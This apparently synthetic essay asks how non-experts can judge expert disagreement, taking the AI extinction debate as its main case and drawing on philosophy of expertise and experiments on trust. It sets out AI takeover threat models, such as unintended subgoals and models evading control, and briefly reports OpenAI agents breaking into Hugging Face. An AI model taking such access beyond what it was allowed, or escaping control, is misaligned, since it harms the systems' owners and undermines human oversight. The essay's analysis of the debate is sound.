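# Telling a credible expert minority from fringe contrarians, and the case of AI catastrophe warnings

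## What separates dissent from denial, and why AI raises the question

An expert minority is a group of qualified specialists who disagree with most of their field but argue their view by the field's own standards. A contrarian publicly rejects a field's prevailing view, with or without good reason, so the term covers both careful researchers with new data and cranks. Denialism is a narrower term for rejecting a well-supported finding with tactics that imitate scientific debate, such as fake experts, selective evidence and impossible demands for proof.

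People outside a field often cannot follow the technical argument, but they still have to decide whether they are listening to a credible expert minority or to fringe contrarians. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a clear case of this problem. Some of its best-known researchers warn that the technology could end human life, while others with similar honours call the warning science fiction. Some critics consider the warning a fringe belief, and some advocates compare dismissing it to denying climate change.

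### Five features of denialism

The usual checklist for identifying denialism comes from public health. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) adopts a definition by the Hoofnagle brothers, a lawyer and a physiologist, who describe denialism as the use of "rhetorical arguments to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none", with the aim of rejecting something on which scientists agree. The paper lists five features, some or all of which denialists combine.

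1. Conspiracy claims. Denialists put agreement among specialists down to collusion, and they treat peer review (the vetting of papers by other specialists) as a way to silence critics. An internal Philip Morris report of 1983 described research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" that worked like a cartel.
2. Fake experts. These people present themselves as specialists while their views contradict established knowledge. In the 1980s a Philip Morris executive planned the recruitment of scientists, known inside the company as "Whitecoats", to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke. Attacks on the real experts often go with this.
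3. Selective evidence. Campaigners against immunisation went on citing a study of 12 children with autism after 10 of its 13 authors had withdrawn the suggestion of a link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.
4. Impossible expectations. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard under which an odds ratio of 2 or less (at most a doubling of the odds of disease) would not count as strong enough evidence of a cause. A large body of research on many hazards would have failed it.
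5. Faulty logic. Examples are straw men, false analogies and the excluded middle, as when someone argues that doubt about passive smoking and breast cancer is reason to doubt that passive smoking causes any disease.

Before giving their checklist, Diethelm and McKee state that an overwhelming consensus on the evidence already exists in all their examples. The checklist works only under that condition. Without it, the five features describe bad arguing, which people who are right also do. This matters because Diethelm and McKee advise scientists to stop debating the subject with denialists and to expose their tactics instead. That is sensible advice when the label fits, but scientists who apply the label wrongly give themselves a reason to ignore their critics.

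In conservation biology, the label of denial has been misapplied. Two biologists, Ricciardi and Ryan, listed 77 works as denying the harm that invasive species do, and reported using the five features to pick them. Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, re-examined the 75 published in English. Munro, who was new to the dispute, checked them all against the same five features. He found no work that rejected a scientific fact, five with passages that might fit one of the features, and one that fitted two. The three concluded that the dispute was about values, because whether a newly arrived plant does "harm" depends partly on what people want from a landscape. Ricciardi and Ryan had also objected that many of the critics they listed were philosophers or social scientists and that the critics wrote outside refereed journals.

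One reader's judgement is weak evidence, and Munro and colleagues call the exercise highly subjective. Still, two sets of readers applied the same checklist to nearly the same texts, and one found 77 cases and the other at most five. That gap lends some weight to a complaint from a less neutral source. In *The Denialism Frame*, an essay posted on Judith Curry's climate blog, West (2016) called the whole frame "inadequately testable", though he accepted that Diethelm and McKee had written the standard work on it. Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke* objected that the label groups people who question the hazards of second-hand smoke with people who deny the Holocaust.

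### Markers, and two questions to ask of them

Most readers rely on markers rather than a checklist. A marker is a feature of a speaker or claim that a non-expert can observe and treat as a sign of credibility, such as a university post, a peer-reviewed paper or the name of a funder.

Suppose a woman with toothache, in a town where she knows nobody, picks the dentist with the smartest waiting room. Researchers could study whether patients generally choose this way by showing them photographs of waiting rooms. This is a question of marker use, which is whether people rely on a marker. Researchers would need dental records to find out whether fillings from dentists with smart waiting rooms last longer. That bears on marker validity, which is whether the marker separates good dentists from bad ones or, in a scientific dispute, sound claims from unsound ones.

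People may use markers that aren't valid and overlook ones that are. Patients may trust a dentist because of the waiting room, although it predicts nothing, and never ask how many root canals the dentist has done, which might predict a good deal. Every marker therefore needs separate evidence on whether people use it and whether it is valid.

Whether a credential is a valid test of expertise also depends on who is being compared. A dental licence separates dentists from impostors, but it doesn't help a patient choose between two licensed dentists. Credentials have the same limit in much of the AI dispute, because people on opposite sides hold many of the same ones.

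### The dispute over AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. The argument for taking it seriously starts from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. An AGI pursuing a goal may adopt subgoals nobody intended. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton warned in September 2026 that such subgoals could lead AI to want to get rid of people even if no human meant any harm. People might then be unable to stop it. In a BBC interview reported in Zougla's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» προειδοποιεί*, Hinton said he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling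 its mother.

Alarmed experts are AI specialists who publicly treat AI catastrophe as a serious possibility that calls for action. The most prominent is Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) recounts that he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and won the Nobel Prize in Physics a year later. In December 2024 he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. By September 2026 he thought 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He made both remarks in a BBC interview reported in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

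In November Hinton passed on a warning of a nearer danger from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) rightly calls the projection subjective. The figures from Hinton and Christiano concern different events over different periods, one is conditional, and none can be based on a count of past cases.

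Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an official review of the research. He signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and IBTimes Australia quotes him telling Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control are "on the horizon". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote *Human Compatible*, told Obsolete's writer that the case "isn't about imminence". If he is right, a year of slow AI progress does little to refute it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly said in the same set of interviews that the prospect of AGI at any time in the next thirty years would already justify a lot of work on safety.

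Dismissive experts are AI specialists who publicly treat AI catastrophe as too unlikely or too ill-defined to guide action. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried about extinction "at all". He told an audience in Paris that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). His company is working on a different design meant to understand the physical world, so he does not hold that machines must stay limited. He expects progress to come gradually and field by field, and said in Seoul that no superhuman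 system could therefore suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, co-founded the teaching platform Coursera and founded DeepLearning.AI. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". He had told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds were about one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent over a decade is a million times higher. Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the company Adaption, likewise said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she wants the discussion anchored to evidence.

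LeCun and Ng have both offered explanations for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blames leaky containment. NDTV Profit reports that Ng told the audience at a Delhi summit that these were engineering problems, and that AI would become safe as aircraft did, by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The two sides disagree specifically about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. Ng's comparison holds if they do, but the alarmed experts doubt that they will.

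Present-harm critics argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that those who expect AI to kill everyone and those who expect it to solve everything tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and close. She wants regulators to look at damage to the environment, labour, education and healthcare, and repeated the point in November in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). More fundamentally, Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not name a coherent set of technologies and never has, which would leave "the risk from AI" without a clear subject.

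Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. In Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she says that hypothetical scenarios draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. She and Bender also argue, in an essay available in Turkish as Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), that talk of models out of control shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

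Gebru and Ng both suspect that companies stoke fear to influence regulation, but they worry about different outcomes. Ng expects rules that block competitors' freely available models. Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accuses the companies of seeking to police themselves and so escape liability under existing law. Critics who focus on AI's present harms are often closer to the alarmed experts than to Ng on whether regulation is needed.

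### No settled finding to deny

A person who denies that smoking causes cancer denies a finding, whereas AI catastrophe is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and specialists do not agree on whether it will happen. Diethelm and McKee define denialism as the rejection of a scientific consensus, so neither LeCun nor Hinton can be a denialist on this question, however either of them argues.

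Anyone who applies the checklist anyway will find matches on every side. Ng's charge that the industry stirs up fear resembles a conspiracy claim, and Constantin, whose outlet looked into the latest wave of warnings, found imitation rather than coordination. But companies do have the incentives Ng describes, and Diethelm and McKee concede that some conspiracies are real. LeCun calls the head of Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders share the alarm, "deluded". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a cautionary forecast about AI, calls posts by two White House advisers "deranged and/or dishonest". Demanding evidence of an event that has never happened can be an impossible expectation, and so can demanding proof that a machine will never escape control, but either demand can equally be ordinary caution.

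Whether a view is a minority view depends on whom you count. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, LeCun is the only one who is not deeply concerned, so the dismissive view is the minority in that group. Obsolete, looking at the whole field, describes the alarmed as a small but influential community whose outlook is "far from a universally shared perspective". It is also unclear who should be counted. People who build the largest models know things outsiders do not, but Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, maintains that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic could testify to what his colleagues think, but that some of his claims lay outside his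 expertise and the media too rarely make the distinction.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Bender and Gebru's claim that regulators should deal with present harms first is partly a judgement about whose injuries matter most and how to weigh a certain harm against an uncertain one. Calling their claim denial would repeat the mistake that Munro and colleagues found in the dispute over invasive species.

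### What different kinds of evidence can show

How people use markers of credibility, such as job titles, is the easier question to study. Experimenters can show two groups the same statement under different job titles and compare how far each group believes it. The result holds for the people tested, who usually read a short text, but it does not show whether the statement is true.

Testing whether a check can tell credible dissenters from fringe contrarians requires cases with a known outcome. No AI catastrophe has happened, and if one did, there might be nobody left to check who had predicted it. Researchers therefore have to use cases from other fields where the dispute has been settled, or smaller predictions by AI specialists that can now be checked. Philosophers can work out which checks would be informative for a non-expert to carry out, but not whether any non-experts carry them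 out.

Counts of papers, signatures and press quotations measure how visible a view is. Surveys come closer to measuring how many specialists hold it, but the results depend on who was asked, who replied and how the questions were worded, and a majority can be wrong. Field studies can trace where work on AI catastrophe appears and who reviews it. If little of it reaches refereed journals, the work may be weak, or editors may not want papers on the subject. A report from an officially mandated panel shows what its members could agree to write. Funding records show that a speaker has a stake, but not whether it changed what the speaker said. An analogy with tobacco or climate is useful only to the extent that the cases are alike. A single episode, traced from the first statement to the headlines, can show how markers of credibility worked in that case, but not how often they work that way.

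## What philosophers say a non-expert can check

When experts contradict each other, a non-expert can try to settle the question herself or work out which of them is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a recent challenge to the second approach, concedes that the first is very unpromising because training gives experts such an advantage. Most philosophers who write on the problem have therefore looked for ways to check an expert's reliability. Their work bears on whether markers of reliability are valid, rather than on how non-experts use them.

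### Five sources of evidence

The usual starting point is Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, who imagined a novice listening to two self-described experts. She has no opinions on their subject that she trusts enough to use. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still help her:

1. the arguments that each side gives for its view and against the other;
2. agreement from further experts;
3. appraisals of the two by other experts, including credentials such as degrees and posts;
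4. the interests and biases of each speaker;
5. their track records.

The novice can't check most of what the experts say, but she can watch how they respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes that as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to speed and fluency, since a coached witness can have both.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners award a doctorate to candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider basic. A credential is therefore evidence that established people in the field approve of the speaker, which is useful to a novice only if those people are reliable.

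Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which studies were wrong, and companies may have funded research on the more promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. If researchers who compete for grants habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, a novice who asks another researcher in the field for a second opinion will hear the same overstatement.

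Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who doesn't know the subject can't mark the experts' past answers herself, but Goldman points out that some answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on the day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some knowledge that other people lack, and can then vouch for other experts.

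This works badly for AI catastrophe itself. If the next decade passes safely, a reader who began with equal confidence in Hinton's estimate of 10% and Ng's of one in 10 million should end up only about 53% confident in Ng's, because Hinton's estimate also implied a 90% chance of a safe decade. Smaller claims, such as LeCun's expectation of gradual progress, are easier to check.

### When more experts add more evidence

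Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show that five experts who say the same thing may give a novice only one piece of evidence.

An expert's statement is evidence for a claim if she is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If she is twice as likely, her statement doubles the odds. For two experts, A and B, who both assert the claim, the rule is:

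odds after = odds before × [P(A asserts it, if true) ÷ P(A asserts it, if false)] × [P(B asserts it, given that A does, if true) ÷ P(B asserts it, given that A does, if false)]

The last bracket measures how much evidence B's agreement adds. If B believes whatever A believes, as a guru's disciple does, both probabilities in it are 1 and B adds nothing. The same is true if B sides with A 80% of the time whether A is right or wrong, because the bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. B adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with A when A is right than when A is wrong.

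The table gives invented figures for five experts who agree that a claim is true. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the claim is true, and the first expert doubles those odds in every row. In the middle row, each of the other four experts is 1.5 times as likely to agree with the earlier ones if the claim is true as if it is false.

| The other four experts | Total effect on the odds | Final probability |
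|---|---|---|
| Reach the view independently | 32 times | 89% |
| Check it in part for themselves | about 10 times | 72% |
| Merely repeat the first expert | 2 times | 33% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If each independent opinion doubles the odds that a side is right, three independent experts multiply their side's odds by 8. Ten opponents who all repeat one colleague only halve those odds, which leaves them 4 times higher than at the start. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who he says would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

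The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about experts' independence from one another could assume it until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field so often take their views from the same third party. He did think that scientists who criticise one another's work should be presumed partly independent. An expert can gain this partial independence by running a separate experiment, or by hearing a colleague's reasons, looking for objections the colleague missed and finding answers to them.

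In the case of AI, a list of names is therefore less useful than an account of how each person came to their view. If several alarmed experts took their view from the same institute or book, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view independently. The same is true of dismissive experts who took theirs from one admired colleague.

### Does the speaker answer critics?

Anderson was more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for the purposes of democracy. She proposed tests of a speaker's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, plus a test of whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus.

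Her scale of expertise has eight steps. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists with doctorates in other fields are low down, and people who regularly publish refereed research in the field are near the top. The highest step is for leaders of the field, whom a reader can recognise by prizes such as the Nobel. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all on that step as AI researchers, so the scale can't separate them. To use the scale, a reader also needs to know which field the question belongs to. Whether people will keep control of very capable machines is partly a question about politics and institutions, and on that part all three may count as scientists from another field.

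To judge honesty, Anderson tells readers to look for conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable to other inquirers. Speakers fail this test if they withhold data or methods without good reason, avoid refereed journals, take their case to the press before presenting it to other experts, or associate with crackpots.

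They also fail if they keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality and illustrates it with an imaginary exchange. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils from a four-legged animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The first speaker repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't responded to the evidence. Even a false reply, such as that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, would have counted as a response.

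Anderson's real example is a reconstruction of a thousand years of northern temperatures, known as the hockey stick for its steep recent rise. Two critics attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors and confirmed the main result, and one of the original researchers published a corrected version using better data. Anderson reports that opponents kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper and ignored both the investigation and the correction. The scientists engaged with their critics by admitting mistakes, which is a better sign of credibility than having a quick reply to everything.

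Anderson recognises that the test has limits. Scientists can't answer every amateur theory, so silence counts against a speaker only when a reader can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other. A speaker can also pass the test by giving bad answers. Levy (2018), in *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, points out that practised creationist debaters have a response to every objection. Some also make so many points so quickly that an opponent can rebut only a few and appears to be the one failing to answer.

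Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, reject both responsiveness to criticism and acceptance of some of the field's standards as criteria for deciding which dissenters deserve a hearing. The first criterion could exclude a researcher who stubbornly ignores her critics but has found a real error. Engagement with critics is better used as evidence of how much to rely on someone's word than as a condition for listening to her.

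Used that way, it applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Russell and Toner have answered the objection that AGI may be a long way off by saying that their case doesn't depend on its being close. A critic who repeats the objection without addressing their answer does what Anderson's fossil sceptic does. So does an alarmed expert who keeps warning that machines will escape control without addressing Ng's comparison with aircraft. LeCun's and Ng's explanations of the Hugging Face break-in at least have the form of a reply. LeCun's remark that the head of Anthropic is "deluded" doesn't, though one insult is poor evidence of how he usually argues.

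### Consensus, and what to do without one

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts once it is firmly in place, even if a handful of scientists dissent or a few members of the majority have behaved badly. She gives more weight to agreement among experts with different specialities, methods and evidence, because they are more likely to catch one another's biases. Readers can check for a consensus in reviews of the refereed literature, surveys of experts and statements from leading scientific bodies.

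Anderson's example of a literature review is a 2004 survey of climate papers by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. In it, 75% of the papers endorsed or took for granted the view that people are changing the climate, 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected the view. Anderson infers that dissenters either hadn't submitted their views to their peers or hadn't persuaded them. A reader can't tell from the survey alone which of these happened, or whether the peers judged fairly.

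Anderson advises suspending judgement until a consensus exists. For AI catastrophe, that seems right as a rule about belief, but it gives a government little help. Officials must either let development continue while they wait for agreement or restrict it on a warning that may be false, so they have to consider how much harm each choice would do if it were wrong.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

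Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, used it to distinguish useful dissent from dissent that holds science back. By dissent they mean objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. They take climate science as their main case and distinguish two kinds of risk. Producer risks are the costs that fall on industry if people wrongly accept that its product is dangerous. Public risks are the harms to everyone else if people wrongly reject it. On their account, dissent is harmful if all four of these conditions hold:

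1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences beyond science.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's established standards.
3. The dissenters refuse to tolerate producer risks and accept public risks instead.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner offer these as sufficient conditions. Dissent that meets all four is harmful, but dissent that misses one isn't thereby cleared.

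The first condition holds for the claim that the danger of AI catastrophe is serious enough to justify restrictions, because wrongly dismissing that claim would be about as severe a mistake as anyone could make. The second is hard to apply, because forecasting human extinction has no settled standards for LeCun and Ng to violate. The third might fit a company that dismisses the danger in order to keep selling, but applying it to a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary would mean guessing at the researcher's motives.

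The fourth condition fits only in part. If the warning is true and governments ignore it, everyone suffers, including the developers. If it is false and governments act on it, the developers lose money. Patients who would have benefited from the technology might also lose out, as might the builders of freely available models and, if regulators neglect them, people whom existing systems already injure. Some AI producers are warning of the danger, whereas tobacco producers denied it.

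The same question therefore applies to alarmed experts. Someone who accepts weak evidence because extinction would be so terrible is asking other people to bear the burden of a possible false alarm. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much worse it would be to ignore a true warning than to heed a false one. If it would be 1,000 times worse, precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Hinton's estimate is far above that threshold and Ng's is far below it. If it would be more than 10 million times worse, even Ng's estimate would justify precaution, but so would a crank's prophecy that a reader thought equally likely. Comparing the harms of the two errors can help a government decide how much evidence to demand before it acts, but not which speaker is credible.

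De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, accept that unfounded dissent can intimidate scientists and obstruct good policy, but argue that the commonly proposed criteria for identifying it are flawed. They also argue that the usual ways of tackling it don't work and may make matters worse. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, still tries to identify such dissent, using three conditions of his own. These concern dissent that comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes inductive risks (the risks of being wrong) unjustly, or uses thresholds of evidence outside an accepted range. The third condition is of little use for AI catastrophe, because there is no agreed range.

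### When the refutation is in dispute

Levy raises a more basic objection to Anderson's approach. Anderson counts it against speakers when they neither withdraw nor defend claims that others have refuted, but the two sides often disagree about whether the claims have been refuted. People who think vaccines cause autism deny that scientists have disproved it, and they accuse the scientists of ignoring contrary evidence. A non-expert would have to settle the scientific question before she could tell who is being dishonest, but she turned to these tests because she couldn't settle it.

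Levy's objection doesn't defeat the fossil example, because the listener there only has to notice that the other man hasn't replied, not decide that the palaeontologist is right. But this narrower test catches only the most blatant cases, and the objection applies to the rest.

In the quarrel over invasive species denialism, Anderson's tests can count against both sides. Ricciardi and Ryan accused their critics of avoiding peer review, which Anderson considers a bad sign. Munro and colleagues, who rechecked the two biologists' list, reply that bold ideas often can't get past conservative referees. They also complain that Ricciardi and Ryan responded to criticism of their values by restating their science. When they asked Ricciardi for the passages behind his classification, he said that he and Ryan had kept only some notes, not a list of the passages. Ryan later mentioned extensive notes,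 but Ricciardi declined to share them. Anderson also considers withholding data without good reason a bad sign, so by her tests Ricciardi and Ryan have to explain their own conduct, although this account comes from their opponents.

An outsider can't tell from any of this whether the critics were denying a fact. One widely used definition of an invasive species is a species that people have introduced and that has a negative impact. Invasive species are then harmful by definition, so a critic who objects to the definition can seem to be rejecting the evidence. The term "AI catastrophe" could cause similar confusion, because people who disagree about what counts as losing control may seem to disagree about the facts.

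Levy also doubts that non-experts can fall back on credentials and consensus, because the same fault can affect both. If universities refuse to hire dissenters and journals refuse to print them, nearly all well-credentialed authors will agree whether the majority view is right or wrong. In Goldman's formula, each additional author then leaves the odds that the view is right unchanged. Levy doesn't claim that this has happened with vaccines, but he argues that a non-expert who suspects it has can't use degrees and publications to reassure herself, because they come from the institutions she distrusts.

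The markers are also easy to imitate. A small group of socially conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians, and when it condemned gender reassignment surgery in 2016, many people mistook its statement for the profession's view. The much larger American Academy of Pediatrics took a different position. Drug companies once worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional publications that looked like refereed journals. Allchin (2021), in *Who Speaks for Science?*, borrows Oreskes's phrase "facsimile science" for such material and argues that people who fall for it trust science but have mistaken an imitation for the real thing. Protesters who blamed Covid-19 on 5G phone masts, for instance, pointed to maps that showed outbreaks and masts in the same places but left out population density.

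Levy concludes from this that nobody can reasonably expect ordinary people to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones on such questions. His examples don't support so strong a claim. As Levy himself says, a reader who learns that the Academy has a far broader membership than the College has learned something useful. She can't be certain of such markers, but they may still improve her chances of picking the reliable source.

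### Rejecting experts for sensible reasons

Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, thinks that people often rely on good cues and still end up rejecting what the experts say. People judge a speaker by competence, which protects them from fools, and by benevolence, which protects them from exploitation. Shared values are a reasonable sign of benevolence, since someone who shares my values will probably promote what I care about. Once a scientific question has become political, stating the experts' view can mark a speaker as being on the other side. Conservative Americans may then see that climate scientists are competent and still distrust them.

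Levy argues that ignorance and poor reasoning don't explain the pattern, because American conservatives with more scientific knowledge and better reasoning skills are less likely than other conservatives to accept the consensus on climate change. He concludes that liberals who accept it are using the same method as conservatives, which is to trust people who share their values, and are lucky that their chain of trust leads back to the relevant scientists. The correlations fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, that clever people on both sides are better at defending what they already want to believe.

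If Levy is right, a reader's distrust may be weak evidence of how well she reasons. She is using a sensible cue if she dismisses an AI company's warning because the company wants to shape the rules, or discounts a company's reassurance because it has a product to sell, but in either case she may be rejecting a true statement.

Philosophers disagree about what would help. Intemann and de Melo-Martin, in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, would put most of the effort into making scientists worthy of trust and less into attacking dissenting views. Levy also wants to restore trust but expects this to take some coercion, because people who profit from imitation have no reason to stop. He wants universities to refuse to pay fake journals' fees and to give researchers no credit for publishing in them.

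## Experiments on who is speaking: expertise, affiliation and vested interest

When a news story quotes two specialists who disagree, it usually gives little more than each one's name, job and employer. Goldman and Anderson say readers should check whether the job is in the right field and whether the employer has a stake in the answer. Psychologists have tested whether people make these checks.

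### The critic's field and the critic's employer

*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments of this kind. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words each that looked like newspaper cuttings. The headlines came from real articles in *Nature* and *Science*, on subjects that few people have strong feelings about, such as how high the northern black swift flies on moonlit nights. In every item, a scientist made a claim and a second specialist called the findings "debatable".

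The researchers varied two facts about this critic. In half the items the critic worked in the relevant field, for example as an evolutionary ecologist, and in the other half the critic worked in a different field, for example as a microbiologist. Half the critics also had a vested interest, either because they worked for a company that the finding could hurt, such as a maker of weight-loss pills, or because they backed a rival theory. Combining the two facts gave four kinds of critic (a 2 by 2 design), and each participant saw all four. The critic always had the same title as the first scientist, such as professor. After each item, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they trusted the first scientist and how far they believed the claim.

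The team ran the experiment on 105 first-year psychology students, then on two groups recruited online: 110 people of 22 nationalities, and later 105 Australians. Each cell of the table gives the average rating when the critic was in the right field or had no vested interest, followed by the average when the critic was in the wrong field or had a vested interest. The number in brackets is Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

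| | Students | Online, mixed nationalities | Australians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's field: trust in the first scientist | 5.83, 6.54 (0.39) | 6.03, 6.55 (0.26) | 6.55, 7.05 (0.27) |
| Critic's field: belief in the claim | 5.54, 6.19 (0.32) | 5.94, 6.24 (0.14) | 6.37, 6.83 (0.24) |
| Critic's interest: trust in the first scientist | 6.05, 6.32 (0.15) | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Critic's interest: belief in the claim | 5.67, 6.06 (0.21) | no clear effect | no clear effect |

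All three groups trusted the first scientist more, and believed the claim more, when the critic came from the wrong field. The effects are small, but the texts differed by only a word or two. Vested interest affected only the students. The paper's abstract reports an effect on their belief but not their trust, while the results section reports a small effect on both. The student experiment detected an effect of 0.15, and the other two groups were about the same size, so a similar effect in them would probably have been detected too.

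Readers who respond identically to a disinterested critic and one with a vested interest seem to be making a mistake. Suppose a disinterested expert calls sound findings debatable 20% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. By the formula Goldman used, her objection cuts the odds that the finding is sound to a third of their previous value, so a reader who was 75% confident should drop to 50%. If a company's scientist would object 90% of the time whatever the facts, his objection should leave the reader at 75%. These figures are invented, and few real critics are so predictable, but a critic's interests still affect how much weight an objection deserves. The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites also suggest that a sponsor's interest is at least a partly valid marker of bias.

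The third experiment helps to explain this failure, because the Australians also rated their trust in the critic. It fell from 5.52 to 3.39 when the critic came from another field (d = 0.93) and from 4.95 to 3.96 when the critic had a vested interest (d = 0.40). Readers therefore trusted a critic with a vested interest less, but this did not restore their trust in the scientist the critic had attacked. Some readers also missed the vested interest. When asked after each item whether the critic had a conflict of interest, participants answered correctly about 12 times out of 16, where guessing would give 8, compared with about 14 for the question on expertise.

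Training may also matter. In all three groups, trust in the first scientist depended on the critic's field only among people who scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. Among the students, vested interest also affected only the higher scorers. Van Antwerpen and colleagues note that first-year psychology students often take a course in research methods, which could explain why vested interest affected them and not the other two groups.

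Their experiments compare kinds of critic but can't show how much any critic reduces trust in scientists. Every item contained a critic, so they had no ratings of the same claims without one. Their conclusion that a disagreeing source can substantially influence people's trust in scientists therefore goes further than the design allows.

Earlier experimenters mostly varied the person making the claim, often by presenting the same speaker as a scientist or a lobbyist. According to the team's review, most found that readers trusted university scientists more than lobbyists or people from institutions with a stake, and a few found no effect on trust or belief. But lobbyists differ from scientists in expertise as well as interest, so part of the gap in trust may have nothing to do with motives. The pill-maker's scientist is a cleaner test of motives, and in that case the effect on belief was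 small or absent.

### Credentials and the reader's own side

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) examined questions that divide Americans by their values, including climate change. The researchers described a scientist with strong credentials and varied which side he took. Readers tended to accept him as an expert when his position suited their outlook and to doubt him when it didn't, although his credentials were the same. The researchers call this cultural cognition, a tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values.

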